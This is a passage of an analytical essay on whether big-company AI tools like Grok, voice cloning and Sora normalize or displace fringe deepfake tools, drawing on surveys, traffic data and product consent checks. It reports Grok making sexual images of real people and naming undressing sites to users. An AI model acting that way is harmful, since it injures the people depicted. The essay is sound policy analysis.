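The undressing sites kept a large business between December and March, even though Grok was free and far better known for part of that time. Together, the 181 sites that ISD identified averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month, though someone who visited several sites may be counted more than once. The sites offered privacy and full nudity, which a public reply from Grok often did not. One Telegram user complained that "too many people using grok under girls post" would ruin it for those who preferred private groups.

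Some visitors also seem to have moved in the opposite direction, from X to fringe sites. X sent 1.3 million visits to the ten busiest sites ISD studied over the three months, slightly under 1 percent of their traffic. Patane found users who replied to pictures of nearly naked women, some of which Grok had made, and asked which app could do this. Grok named undressing services and linked to their websites. Patane could not tell whether these users were customers or were promoting the services, and he does not count such exchanges. But the exchanges show that a large company's product can advertise fringe tools instead of replacing them.

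Weekly counts of visits to a fixed list of undressing sites, by country, would settle much of this. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January over the pictures. If visits from those two countries rose during the bans while visits from their neighbours stayed level, that would be good evidence that people treated Grok and the undressing sites as substitutes. Companies that measure web traffic probably already have the data.

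## Normalization and the endorsement of a known brand

Anyone who saw Grok undress strangers on X learned that the tool existed and how little effort it took to use. They may also have concluded that many people do this, or that it can't be so bad if a famous company's chatbot does it. *Normalization* is this kind of change in how common or acceptable people think a practice is. Like convenience, it raises t, the share of people aware of a tool who use it to do harm, so a rise in t alone isn't enough to tell which of the two caused it.

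The difference matters for premise (4), because a company can filter misuse of its own product, but a person whose scruples have weakened can use another one. In the earlier example, 200,000 people knew of an undressing website and 5 percent of them used it, which made 10,000 fakes. If a large company's launch makes the practice seem more ordinary and the share rises to 6 percent, the website produces 2,000 more fakes, which even a perfect filter on the company's version would not stop.

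### Beliefs about other people

The psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguishes *descriptive norms*, what people do, from *injunctive norms*, what people approve of. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri similarly distinguishes what we expect others to do from what we think they expect of us. The two kinds of norm can conflict. *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (2019) gives the example of recycling, where people may believe that everybody should recycle while seeing that many do not. It also cites earlier research suggesting that descriptive norms affect behaviour directly, whereas injunctive norms work mainly by changing attitudes.

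Researchers use different questions to measure how common people think a behavior is among their peers and whether they think their peers approve of it. *Observed Normativity and Deviance in Friendship Dyads' Conversations About Sex* asked young people how many of their best friends had probably had sex, and whether those friends thought people their age should wait. The equivalent questions about undressing software would be "How many of your friends have made a fake nude?" and "Would they think less of somebody who did?"

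A public feed full of fakes could raise the answer to the first question without changing the answer to the second. Some evidence for this comes from other media. Several studies cited in *Sex-Related Online Behaviors, Perceived Peer Norms and Adolescents' Experience with Sexual Behavior* found that adolescents who saw more sexual content on television or in magazines gave higher estimates of how many of their peers were sexually experienced. Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the exposure or the higher estimates came first.

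*Desensitization* is a separate route, in which repeated exposure weakens an emotional reaction. Someone may find the hundredth fake less disturbing than the first and still believe that few people make fakes and nearly everyone disapproves of them.

The *endorsement effect* is the part of normalization that comes from a known company's name. A known name can lead customers to think that respectable people see nothing wrong with the practice, or merely that the product is legal and won't steal their card number. ISD found that many undressing sites display mainstream payment options as "familiar trust signals", although the money often goes through cryptocurrency intermediaries instead. The operators presumably believe that familiar names reassure customers, but a customer can trust a payment button without thinking that the payment company approves of fake nudes.

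### Changing only the name

A researcher could test whether a known brand makes people more willing to use an undressing program, or more accepting of it, by describing the same program to several thousand people. The description would say that it is free, needs one photograph and one click, and produces pictures of a stated quality. Half of the participants would read that an unknown website offers it, and the other half that it is a feature in a well-known company's app. Both groups would then know about the program and could use it with equal ease, so if more people in the second group would use it or find it acceptable, the difference must be due to the company's name.

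The researcher would have to tell both groups the same number of users, since people would otherwise assume that the famous version had more. Further groups could test the other routes, for instance by changing the stated number of users or by first showing participants dozens of fakes of invented people.

| Route | What changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Effort | Use rises only where the new version is easier |
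| Descriptive norm | Belief about how many people do it | Use rises with the reported number of users, whoever makes the tool |
| Injunctive norm | Belief about how many people approve | Users expect less criticism and hide what they do less |
| Desensitization | Emotional reaction | People who have seen many fakes react less, whatever the brand |
| Endorsement effect | The company's name | Use or acceptance rises even where the fringe tool was equally easy |

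The last effect could also be negative, since people who dislike a company may think worse of a practice once the company adopts it.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment, or one that tests whether hosting by a large platform makes people more willing to create such images. Eaton and colleagues (2025) used a similar method. They showed participants in the United States, Britain and Australia computer-generated nude images of women and men of different races, and asked who was to blame for making and sharing each image and how much harm it did. Participants thought female victims suffered more than male ones. Men held perpetrators less responsible than women did, and Americans blamed victims more than the British and Australians did. The experiment varied the victim but not the tool. A version that kept the victim the same and varied the company would supply much of the missing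 evidence, though it would still measure judgements rather than behaviour.

### What people tell surveys

Critics often write as if normalization had already happened. Ding and colleagues state that generative AI "perpetuates a culture of non-consent at scale", and the child-safety organisation Thorn warns in *Deepfake nudes and young people* that the ease of misuse risks normalizing it. In a survey of 224 university students reported by ICMEC Australia (2026), 205 named the normalization of digital sexual violence as a long-term risk of undressing apps. These are forecasts, and the students' answer suggests that they disapproved.

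The largest survey of attitudes to deepfake pornography, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), covered 16,693 adults in ten countries, polled through YouGov in May and June 2023. Only 28.1 percent knew even a little about the subject, so the questionnaire explained it before asking for opinions. Respondents rated the statement that people "shouldn't get upset" if somebody made a fake video of them without permission, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was between 1.4 and 1.8 in every country.

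Respondents also rated acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be). They rated sharing a sexual fake 0.68 points higher than viewing one, and sharing a real intimate image another 0.27 points higher. They made almost no distinction between celebrities and ordinary people. Women were stricter than men throughout. About 1 percent of all respondents reported having made a sexual fake, and 6.2 percent reported having watched one of a celebrity.

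Respondents rated paying somebody to make a fake 0.33 points worse than making it oneself, and Umbach and colleagues suggest that people may take the extra trouble as a sign of malice. If so, a product that removes the trouble could make its users look less malicious, to others and perhaps to themselves, and convenience would be one of the causes of normalization. This is only a guess about one difference in ratings, but an experimenter could easily test it by describing the same fake as taking either a weekend or ten seconds to make.

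Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed making such fakes without consent and opposed sharing them even more, especially when the fake was sexual. Some were noticeably more tolerant of people who only seek out such content. That tolerance matters when a platform shows fakes to a large audience, because viewers may not feel they are doing anything wrong.

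More recent British figures are less reassuring. For *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (2025), Desroches, Hull and colleagues surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales on behalf of the police's chief scientific adviser. About 25 percent accepted, or felt neutral about, making, viewing, sharing or selling a sexual deepfake of somebody who had not consented. Yet 92 percent agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. If both percentages are shares of all respondents, at least 17 percent held both views. Most respondents also thought that other crimes, such as phone theft, did more harm.

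In one survey scenario, somebody makes an intimate fake of their partner, tells the partner about it, and shares it with other people after an argument. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council release *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), 13 percent of respondents said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9 percent were neutral. A neutral answer may mean indifference, or that the respondent had never thought about the matter. Jacob Paul nevertheless reported for the radio station LBC that one in four Britons were "unconcerned". A headline like that could itself help normalize sexual deepfakes, because it raises readers' estimates of how many other people don't mind them.

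Those who found the practice acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to feel positively about AI and to hold misogynistic views. People under 45 had also seen more deepfakes. Desensitization could explain this pattern, as could a belief that everybody does it. People who already approve may also seek out deepfakes. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

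Only 14 percent of respondents knew about the current law on deepfakes. A person who doesn't know whether a practice is legal might reasonably assume that a well-known company would not offer it if it were a crime, though it is unknown whether people do reason this way.

### Friends, courts and other sources of approval

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held in June 2024 with ten Australians who had made and shared sexual fakes, and with fifteen victims. Approval from friends was a common motive. One man said that his friends were impressed by the quality of his work and that nobody told him not to send it: "it was accepted behavior". Another made sexual fakes of his male friends for stag parties and enjoyed the attention. Seven of the ten had also been involved in the abuse of real intimate images, so many of them belonged to circles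 that tolerated such abuse before the software was available.

Interviews with ten volunteers from a recruitment company's database can't show how common any motive is. They do suggest that the opinions of a few friends often matter most, and a company's launch may hardly affect those. But one person in a group chat who thinks a practice is normal can influence the rest.

Curiosity was another motive, and it partly weakens the critics' case. Several participants had wanted to see what the technology could do, and were surprised at how easy it was. One found it more tempting because no such tools existed when they were young. That sort of temptation should fade as the practice becomes ordinary, so normalization might reduce one motive while strengthening others.

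The best evidence that an institution can change norms concerns same-sex marriage, a subject far removed from deepfakes. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) examines the June 2015 US ruling that established a right to same-sex marriage. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, Tankard and Paluck gave more than 1,600 people an article about the case before the decision. One version presented a favourable ruling as likely and another as unlikely. Participants who read that it was likely thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

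Tankard and Paluck then surveyed another 1,063 people five times between March and late July. After the real ruling, these people thought public support had grown, but their own opinions had not changed. The Behavioral Scientist article *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* concludes that Supreme Court decisions generally change perceptions of the norm, "sometimes dramatically", but not personal views.

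If companies have a similar effect, most surveys about deepfakes could miss it, because they measure respondents' own opinions. A launch could leave those opinions unchanged while convincing people that others had stopped objecting. Someone held back mainly by the fear of disgrace might then go ahead. The high rates of condemnation in the surveys therefore don't rule out normalization.

The Supreme Court, however, decides what the law is and gives its reasons in public, whereas a company that releases an image editor usually forbids fake nudes in its terms of service. American support for same-sex marriage had also been growing for years before the Court ruled on it. It is probably harder to convince people that the public has come to accept something nearly everyone condemns.

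The source of an endorsement also matters. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation. *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) examines how the 2015 ruling affected people abroad. A European survey was under way in Israel when the news broke, so whether a person answered before or after hearing it was more or less a matter of chance. Israeli attitudes to homosexuality became more hostile after the ruling. An endorsement from a distant institution can evidently make people more hostile to what it endorses.

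### Did the Grok scandal strengthen the norm?

A scandal at a large firm might even make the practice less acceptable. Small undressing sites are numerous, obscure and often anonymous, so it is hard for the public to direct its anger at any one of them, whereas X was a single, well-known target. According to Indicator, British, French, German and Indian officials all threatened consequences in January 2026, and the European Commission called Grok's outputs "illegal". Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who co-sponsored the American law against such images, wrote that many of the posts were "unacceptable" and clearly violated the law. X then partly restricted the feature. Anyone who followed the news learned that powerful people across the political spectrum disapproved, which is a very strong injunctive signal.

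Many people already disapproved of deepfakes before the scandal. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey, found that 90 percent of respondents were concerned about deepfakes of all kinds. Four months before the scandal, Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* (2025) reported that 84 percent of respondents in the United States wanted protection against the unauthorised use of a person's voice and likeness.

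But this also makes the reaction harder to interpret. Officials and most of the public already objected, so their anger in January may have expressed the existing norm without strengthening it. Readers of every article that condemned the pictures also learned that there were an enormous number of them. Meanwhile Musk, who had joked about the trend, published or shared at least 30 posts in two days celebrating Grok's growth and features. Indicator called the episode "the new normal", meaning that such images had become a permanent part of life online, which could be true even if everyone disapproved of them.

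Users' later behavior doesn't settle the matter. Requests to Grok fell steeply, which shame could explain, but so could X's restrictions and the fading of the joke. Some users were still getting sexual images of real people from Grok in late March, and private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets that Fontana and colleagues identified. So the outcry did not shame everyone into stopping, even in public view.

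Committed producers seem especially hard to deter. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied sexual deepfakes on three websites around the time of the American law and the closure of MrDeepFakes. They used the volume of other content on each site to estimate how many deepfakes would have appeared without those events. The new law did not suppress production. Regulars on such sites presumably stopped caring about legislators' disapproval long ago, so casual users may well respond differently.

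The reaction of early 2026 is therefore good evidence that mainstreaming did not make officials accept these images, but weak evidence that ordinary people condemn them more than they used to. It is weaker still for the young men whom Desroches and colleagues found most tolerant. Researchers could repeat their April 2025 survey and compare the answers, but any change might be due to the law Britain passed in June 2025, which made it a crime to create such images. If opinions had hardened more among regular users of X than among other people, the scandal would be a likelier cause than the law.

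### Why norms are harder to measure than use

People's use of a tool leaves records, such as downloads, site visits and public posts. To measure a norm, researchers have to ask people about it, and to detect a change they have to ask the same question twice, which they seldom do. In November 2026, Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reported a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by Nicola Henry, who had also worked on the ten-country survey. In Australia, 7.7 percent had been victims, compared with 3.7 percent in 2023. But the earlier figure covered only deepfake videos, while the new one covered any intimate image made or altered with AI, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent doubling is real. Norms are also much less concrete to ask about than whether someone has been a victim.

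The new survey also shows that one prevalence figure can combine different experiences of abuse. Men reported such abuse more than twice as often as women (10.2 percent against 3.8 percent), but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Flynn and colleagues heard about stag-party fakes that the makers considered a joke, and some of the men's cases may be similar.

Changes in rare behaviour are also hard to detect with surveys. In the British police survey, 5 percent of respondents had made a deepfake, and 34 percent of those had made a sexual one of somebody they knew. That is about 29 people out of 1,700. If a repeat survey of the same size found 42, the rate would have risen by almost half, but chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

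Comments in people's own words are also hard to classify consistently. Umbach and colleagues had two researchers sort 1,296 comments by theme, and classed 43 percent as condemning deepfake pornography. The two researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance, with scores between 0.135 and 0.225 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Finally, a change in the norm changes how honestly people answer. After a scandal, some respondents who still see nothing wrong with fake nudes will keep that to themselves, and surveys will overstate the norm against them. If the practice becomes more acceptable, people who had been hiding it may begin to admit it, and reported use will rise even if actual use stays level. Questions about other people reduce this problem, because estimating how many of one's friends have made a fake is less embarrassing than admitting to having made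 one. Such questions also measure the descriptive norm directly, but the large deepfake surveys have unfortunately concentrated on respondents' own views and experiences.

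## Whether safer versions displace worse ones, tested on voice cloning

Premise (4) is that a company's version is safer than the fringe one. Voice cloning is a fairer test of this than undressing software, which has almost no legitimate use. Patients who are losing their speech want much the same software as fraudsters do, and over the past ten years large companies' approaches have ranged from withholding it to selling it.

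### The case for mainstreaming

One argument for release is that it could reduce harm overall even if a large company brings the capability to more people. A small site may have no safety staff, no customer records and no reputation to lose. A large company can check that a speaker has agreed to have their voice copied, mark the audio as artificial, watch for abuse and close accounts. If it fails, regulators know where to find it. Its version may draw people away from worse tools and help those whom the tools served badly. Wide use also teaches the public what the software can do, which should make them harder to fool.

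Each of these claims depends on something else being true.

| Claim | What must be true |
|---|---|
| The company adds consent checks, watermarks and monitoring | The checks stop somebody who has a recording of another person's voice |
| Authorities can hold it to account | Investigators can trace a fake to the product, and the law gives them some power over its maker |
| It draws users from worse tools | The people who leave are misusers, or customers whose money keeps the worse tool running |
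| It serves legitimate needs | Existing tools serve these people badly, and the new checks let them in |
| It gives society time to adapt | People change their habits before misuse becomes common |

The third claim is about *substitution*, the movement of existing users from a fringe tool to an incumbent's version. But a fraudster who wants to copy a stranger's voice has no reason to switch to the incumbent's product if it blocks this. If the product allows it, it is safer only in that it may leave better evidence. A careful product can attract honest users directly, but it can reduce fraud only indirectly, for instance by taking so many honest customers from a careless competitor that the competitor closes.

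### What large companies held back

In November 2016 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, demonstrated VoCo, a program that let an editor change what a person said in a recording by typing new words. It needed about 20 minutes of the person's speech. Adobe never released it. Critics had warned about forged recordings, but Adobe often demonstrates experiments that never become products, so caution may not have been the reason.

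Researchers soon made it easier for others to build the same thing. In 2018 a team at Google published a method for copying a voice from a few seconds of speech, but did not release its code. A year later Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège in Belgium, built an open-source version for his master's thesis and called it Real-Time Voice Cloning. It was free, but using it took some technical skill and the results sounded rather artificial.

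In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, which could clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and in June Meta described Voicebox, which needed two. Both companies mentioned the risk of misuse, and neither released its model. But ElevenLabs had opened its cloning platform to the public that January. Within days, people on 4chan had used it to make celebrities' voices read hateful texts, and ElevenLabs responded by limiting cloning to paying customers, who are easier to identify.

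OpenAI explained its own restraint at more length in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which said that speech resembling real people carries serious risks, especially in an election year. The company had given Voice Engine to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. Before any broad release, it wanted services to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also wanted banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

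But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the same model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a service for developers since November, in both cases using only voices recorded by professional actors. Most people who want software to read aloud don't need it to sound like a particular person, so OpenAI could serve them without letting them copy a voice. Even so, in May 2024 OpenAI withdrew one of the voices after the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like hers, although OpenAI said someone else had recorded it.

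### What large companies ship in late 2026

Apple introduced Personal Voice in 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech. The user reads phrases aloud to their own phone or computer, which then speaks typed text in a similar voice. The first version required 150 phrases and did not accept recordings from elsewhere, according to AARP. Since an update announced by Apple (2025), the device has needed less than a minute to create the voice, and the user reads only ten phrases, or three-word phrases if they struggle with full sentences. According to Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on Mac*, the company limits the feature to the user's own voice and to non-commercial use, and the voice works only with Apple's Live Speech and apps that the user allows.

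Because Apple chooses the phrases at random, a fraudster can't simply play clips from the victim's podcast. They would need another cloning program to speak the phrases, and would then have little need for Apple's. An expert quoted by AARP thought misuse would require control of the victim's device, and called the risk "pretty low". The risk is probably highest between partners who know each other's passcodes. Apple has also cut the amount users must read by more than 90 percent while keeping the random-phrase check, so a company can sometimes make a tool much more convenient for honest users without helping fraudsters much.

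Microsoft Teams and Google Meet translate what a speaker says during a meeting and play the translation in an approximate copy of their voice. The speaker supplies the words as well as the voice, so, mistranslations aside, nobody can use the feature to make a colleague seem to say something they didn't. This restriction probably prevents more harm than any consent procedure.

In Google Meet, speakers have to allow translation of their voice before others can hear the translation, and they can withdraw permission later, according to Google's *Learn about Speech Translation*. Google excludes people under 18 and saves no audio. Google (2026) opened the feature to business customers in January and turned it on by default for their organisations, but each speaker still has to agree.

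Microsoft has moved towards copying users' voices unless they object. When it first announced its Interpreter for Teams, a spokesperson said that users would have to consent before it simulated their voices, UC Today reported. According to Microsoft's *Manage Interpreter agent for your organization*, the Interpreter now copies a licensed user's voice by default when they turn it on, unless they pick a standard voice or an administrator has changed the setting. Microsoft stores no voice samples, and in June Microsoft (2026) announced a control that lets administrators disable simulation altogether. The change will probably harm few people, but it is a small example of normalization, since Microsoft now treats copying an employee's voice as an ordinary setting.

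OpenAI now sells the capability it withheld in 2024, with restrictions. Only eligible customers can create a voice from a recording. They have to apply through the sales team, and each organisation can have at most 20 such voices. The speaker must read out a fixed consent sentence in a voice that matches the sample. The sentence names OpenAI but not the customer who will use the copy. Microsoft's cloning service for developers does better here, because the speaker has to name the company that will use the voice.

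xAI, which develops Grok, has published much looser instructions. According to its guide *Custom Voices*, updated in October 2026, customers upload a clip of up to two minutes and can create up to 30 voices for free. The guide doesn't mention a consent recording, although the website where customers upload the clip may ask for one. The service is available only in the United States, and it excludes Illinois, presumably because of the state's strict biometric data law, which led to Meta's $650 million settlement.

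| Product | Whose voice | Consent check | What an impostor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Personal Voice | The user's own | Reading ten random phrases aloud | The victim's unlocked device, or another cloning tool |
| Google Meet | The person speaking | Permission from each speaker | Little use, since the speaker supplies the words |
| Microsoft Teams | The person speaking | On by default, with a standard voice as an option | Little use, for the same reason |
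| OpenAI custom voices | Anyone who reads the consent sentence | Match between sentence and sample | An approved account and a forged sentence |
| xAI custom voices | Anyone in an uploaded clip | None described in the guide | Possibly just a recording |

Four of these five products support premise (4), and xAI's may not. The difference comes from the design of the product, not the size of the company. Apple, Google and Microsoft each built narrow features for one legitimate purpose, whereas a general cloning service has to rely on its consent check.

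### How well smaller services check consent

An incumbent's version displaces a worse tool only if the existing tools are less safe than its own. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six commercial cloning services by trying to copy an employee's voice from existing audio. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

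Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. According to IT Brew (2025), they asked the testers only to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) noted that four of the services created the clone for free, and Claburn reported that four opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address.

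The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, did somewhat better. Descript required a recorded statement of consent, but Consumer Reports pointed out that a user could generate one with another cloning tool. Resemble AI required live audio for the first clone. The testers got around this by playing a recording of the employee's voice, but the resulting clone was not convincing. So a check can be useful even when someone gets around it, if doing so makes the clone less convincing.

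Descript's weakness also applies to OpenAI's consent sentence, and perhaps to Apple's random phrases. As long as free services clone anyone's voice, a fraudster can use one to forge the consent that a stricter company requires, which makes the incumbent's version less safe. The damage is limited, though, because anyone who can forge a convincing consent sentence already has a copy of the voice good enough to deceive people, and the stricter product could only improve its quality.

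Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists limits of the Consumer Reports study, including its small sample, its reliance on companies' own reports, and the failure of some companies to respond. Any of the six companies may have changed its checks since. Consumer Reports tested no product from a giant like Apple or Google, so its results describe the market a careful incumbent would enter but can't show that incumbents do better.

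### One traced robocall and a lot of untraced fraud

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, concluded that the maker had used ElevenLabs. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call. The magician who made the recording for him said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

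ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account responsible. In February the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal (Slator, *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*, 2024), and it later fined Kramer $6 million. This supports the claim about accountability for hosted services in general, not only large ones. If the magician had run open-source software on a laptop, there would have been no account to suspend, although investigators might still have found Kramer through the phone companies. The blocked list of prominent voices that OpenAI proposed two months after the robocall would probably have stopped this clone.

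Ordinary fraud is much harder to trace. The FBI first counted complaints that mention AI separately in its figures for 2025. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion lost in all internet crime reported to the FBI that year.

Only a small part of the $893 million was clearly lost to cloned voices, and the total for voice cloning can't be calculated from these figures. Victims reported losing just over $5 million in "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a family member in an emergency. Another $30 million went to criminals who used AI to impersonate executives and other business contacts, but that figure combines cloned voices with AI-written emails. The largest share, $632 million, came from investment fraud, where fake celebrity voices are one method among several.

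The FBI also counts a case only if the person complaining mentions AI, so it must miss many victims who never suspected AI was involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* (2026) reports that the bureau thinks its total may be too low. The total could also include cases that involved no AI, since a frightened parent on a bad line may mistake an actor for their child and later conclude that the voice was a clone.

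Other official figures are no more specific. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, reported losses of $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. It told Congress there were over a million reports. But the FTC defines these scams by whom the criminal pretends to be, and many use only a text message or a fake security alert. According to Axios, the agency had no specific data on voice cloning as of March 2025. The ten costliest crimes listed by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, include investment and romance fraud but no category for cloned voices.

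A 2023 survey by McAfee, a security company that sells protection against fraud, suggests a bigger problem. A quarter of its 7,000 respondents said they had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew somebody who had. But several people can know the same victim, so the share of people scammers targeted must be lower.

### What holding back achieved

No fraud appears to have been publicly linked to Personal Voice, to translation in Teams or Meet, or to Voice Engine during its limited trial. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because investigators seldom learn which software a fraudster used. If ten frauds had involved these products and investigators identified the software in one case in a hundred, there would still be a 90 percent chance that none of the ten had been traced to the product used. Voice Engine also had only a handful of partners in 2024, so its clean record is little evidence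 of how safe a wide release would have been.

Adobe may have delayed easy voice cloning by several years. If it had put VoCo into its editing software in 2017, ordinary customers could have forged recordings long before ElevenLabs existed. Several years is the most favourable estimate, because VoCo needed 20 minutes of speech and would have been useless against most private people. OpenAI's decision in 2024 came too late to delay the capability, since ElevenLabs had been open to the public for more than a year. It did limit distribution, because people who used ChatGPT for other things did not come across a voice-cloning tool there.

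It is unclear how much fraud this prevented. Professional fraudsters look for tools and could easily find a free one online. It probably affected casual users most, including teenagers who might have made a fake call as a joke. The FBI's figures count reported crimes and would seldom include these users, so even a large success among them would barely change the figures.

Restraint also had a downside for patients who had lost their speech. Doctors at a Rhode Island hospital group used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working only from a video she had recorded for a school project. Apple's product would have suited her poorly because it asks users to read phrases aloud. OpenAI's current rule that the speaker must read out a sentence of consent would have posed the same problem. The checks that best exclude impostors therefore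 also exclude some of the people with the strongest claim to the technology. A hospital could vouch for such patients, but that takes staff and is hard to offer to millions of users.

Other companies' products reduced this loss. Patients who could still speak could use Personal Voice from 2023, and ElevenLabs could clone a voice from old recordings. The "already out there" argument therefore applies to benefits too, and a wide release of Voice Engine would probably have helped less than this one patient's story suggests.

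The evidence for the claim about adaptation is mixed. OpenAI showed the technology to policymakers in 2023 and published its warning in 2024, so it could warn people without releasing the product. But warnings had limited effect. Sam Altman said at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some financial institutions still accepted a voice as proof of identity. Regulators moved fastest after somebody had misused the technology in the New Hampshire robocall.

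Wide use of own-voice translation could make people more or less alert to cloned voices. Someone who hears a colleague's translated voice in fluent Portuguese learns that software can copy voices. But if slightly artificial voices become normal at work, people may stop treating an odd-sounding call as a warning sign. Researchers could test this by placing staged calls to employees who use the feature and to similar employees who don't.

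### Sora and consent to a likeness

OpenAI tried a consent-based product on a much larger audience with Sora, a social video app that it launched on 30 September 2025. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* (2026) describes how users could scan their faces and insert themselves into generated videos. To register a likeness, which OpenAI called a cameo, a user recorded a short video, moved their head and read out some numbers. They then chose who could use it: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could also withdraw permission and remove videos they appeared in.

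This check was far stronger than the one on a face-swapping site, and it let people make the jokes that attract most users to such software. It also made consent more specific than ticking a box, because the person whose face appeared kept some control after the first recording.

People found several ways around it. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported in October that it had passed the identity check within a day, using public footage of executives and entertainers. OpenAI put a moving watermark on the videos, and other developers soon offered tools to remove it. OpenAI had also exempted historical figures from the consent rule, so people made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until his estate objected and OpenAI blocked them. The app also generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, although he had never registered. OpenAI expressed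 regret and strengthened its filters.

Consent was also less precise than it sounds. Altman let everyone use his likeness, and users quickly made videos of him stealing computer chips from a shop. He presumably expected this and could laugh it off. A less famous user who chose the same setting for a few jokes had also agreed to anything else strangers could get past the filters, at least until the user noticed and changed the setting.

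According to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026), users downloaded the Sora app 100,000 times on its first day, despite needing an invitation, and it passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had. By January 2026 it had fallen out of the top 100 apps on the American iPhone store. In March, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the last day for the app and website, and 24 September for the API.

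Sora had alarmed Hollywood and others (AP, 2026), but OpenAI gave other reasons for closing it. The company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In a statement to Engadget, a spokesperson cited growing demand for computing and said the research team would continue working on robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Civil society groups complained that OpenAI had left people without redress for harms that would outlast the app, according to Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026).

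Sora's closure shows that a safer version can keep people away from worse ones only while it stays on the market, a condition that the case for mainstreaming tends to leave out. A large audience had learned from Sora to enjoy putting real faces into invented scenes, and then OpenAI withdrew the product, which had asked for permission from the people whose faces were used. Some former users probably lost interest, as the falling downloads suggest. Others may have moved to tools with weaker checks, in which case Sora would have increased demand for those tools.

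Nobody appears to have published data on whether Sora kept users away from face-swapping sites. Its closure on 26 April would make a decent experiment, because OpenAI chose the date for commercial reasons unrelated to those sites' popularity. If visits to them rose in the following weeks, compared with visits to similar sites for making videos without real people, then Sora had probably been keeping some users away. The result would be weak evidence about undressing sites, since Sora banned the sexual videos their customers wanted.

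### When substitution is plausible

The indirect route to substitution depends on who pays for the worse tool. Suppose that a careless cloning service has 100,000 customers who pay $10 a month each, and that it costs $600,000 a month to run. If 95 percent of them are honest and an incumbent attracts half of these, the service's revenue falls from $1 million to $525,000. It would have to cut costs, raise prices or close. Now suppose that an undressing site has the same costs and the same number of customers, but only 5 percent of them have consent for the pictures they make. If the incumbent takes half of those, the site's revenue falls by just $25,000 and it carries on. (These figures are invented.)

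Substitution is therefore much more plausible for voice cloning than for undressing software. A safer product could also more plausibly displace a commercial service than free software like Real-Time Voice Cloning, which has no revenue to lose and remains usable after its developer stops maintaining it. Fraudsters who lose a commercial service may turn to free software, but some will lack the skill and others won't make the extra effort.

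A launch by Apple or Google could also take customers from more careful services, such as Descript, and leave the careless ones unaffected, because people who care about consent may already use the careful ones. If the incumbent's own checks are weak, it may also attract new misusers faster than it displaces old ones, as in the earlier break-even arithmetic.

The company could survey new customers, asking which voice-cloning tool they used in the previous month and whether they still use it. The answers could show where honest customers came from. People who commit fraud won't answer truthfully, so the company would need other evidence about them.

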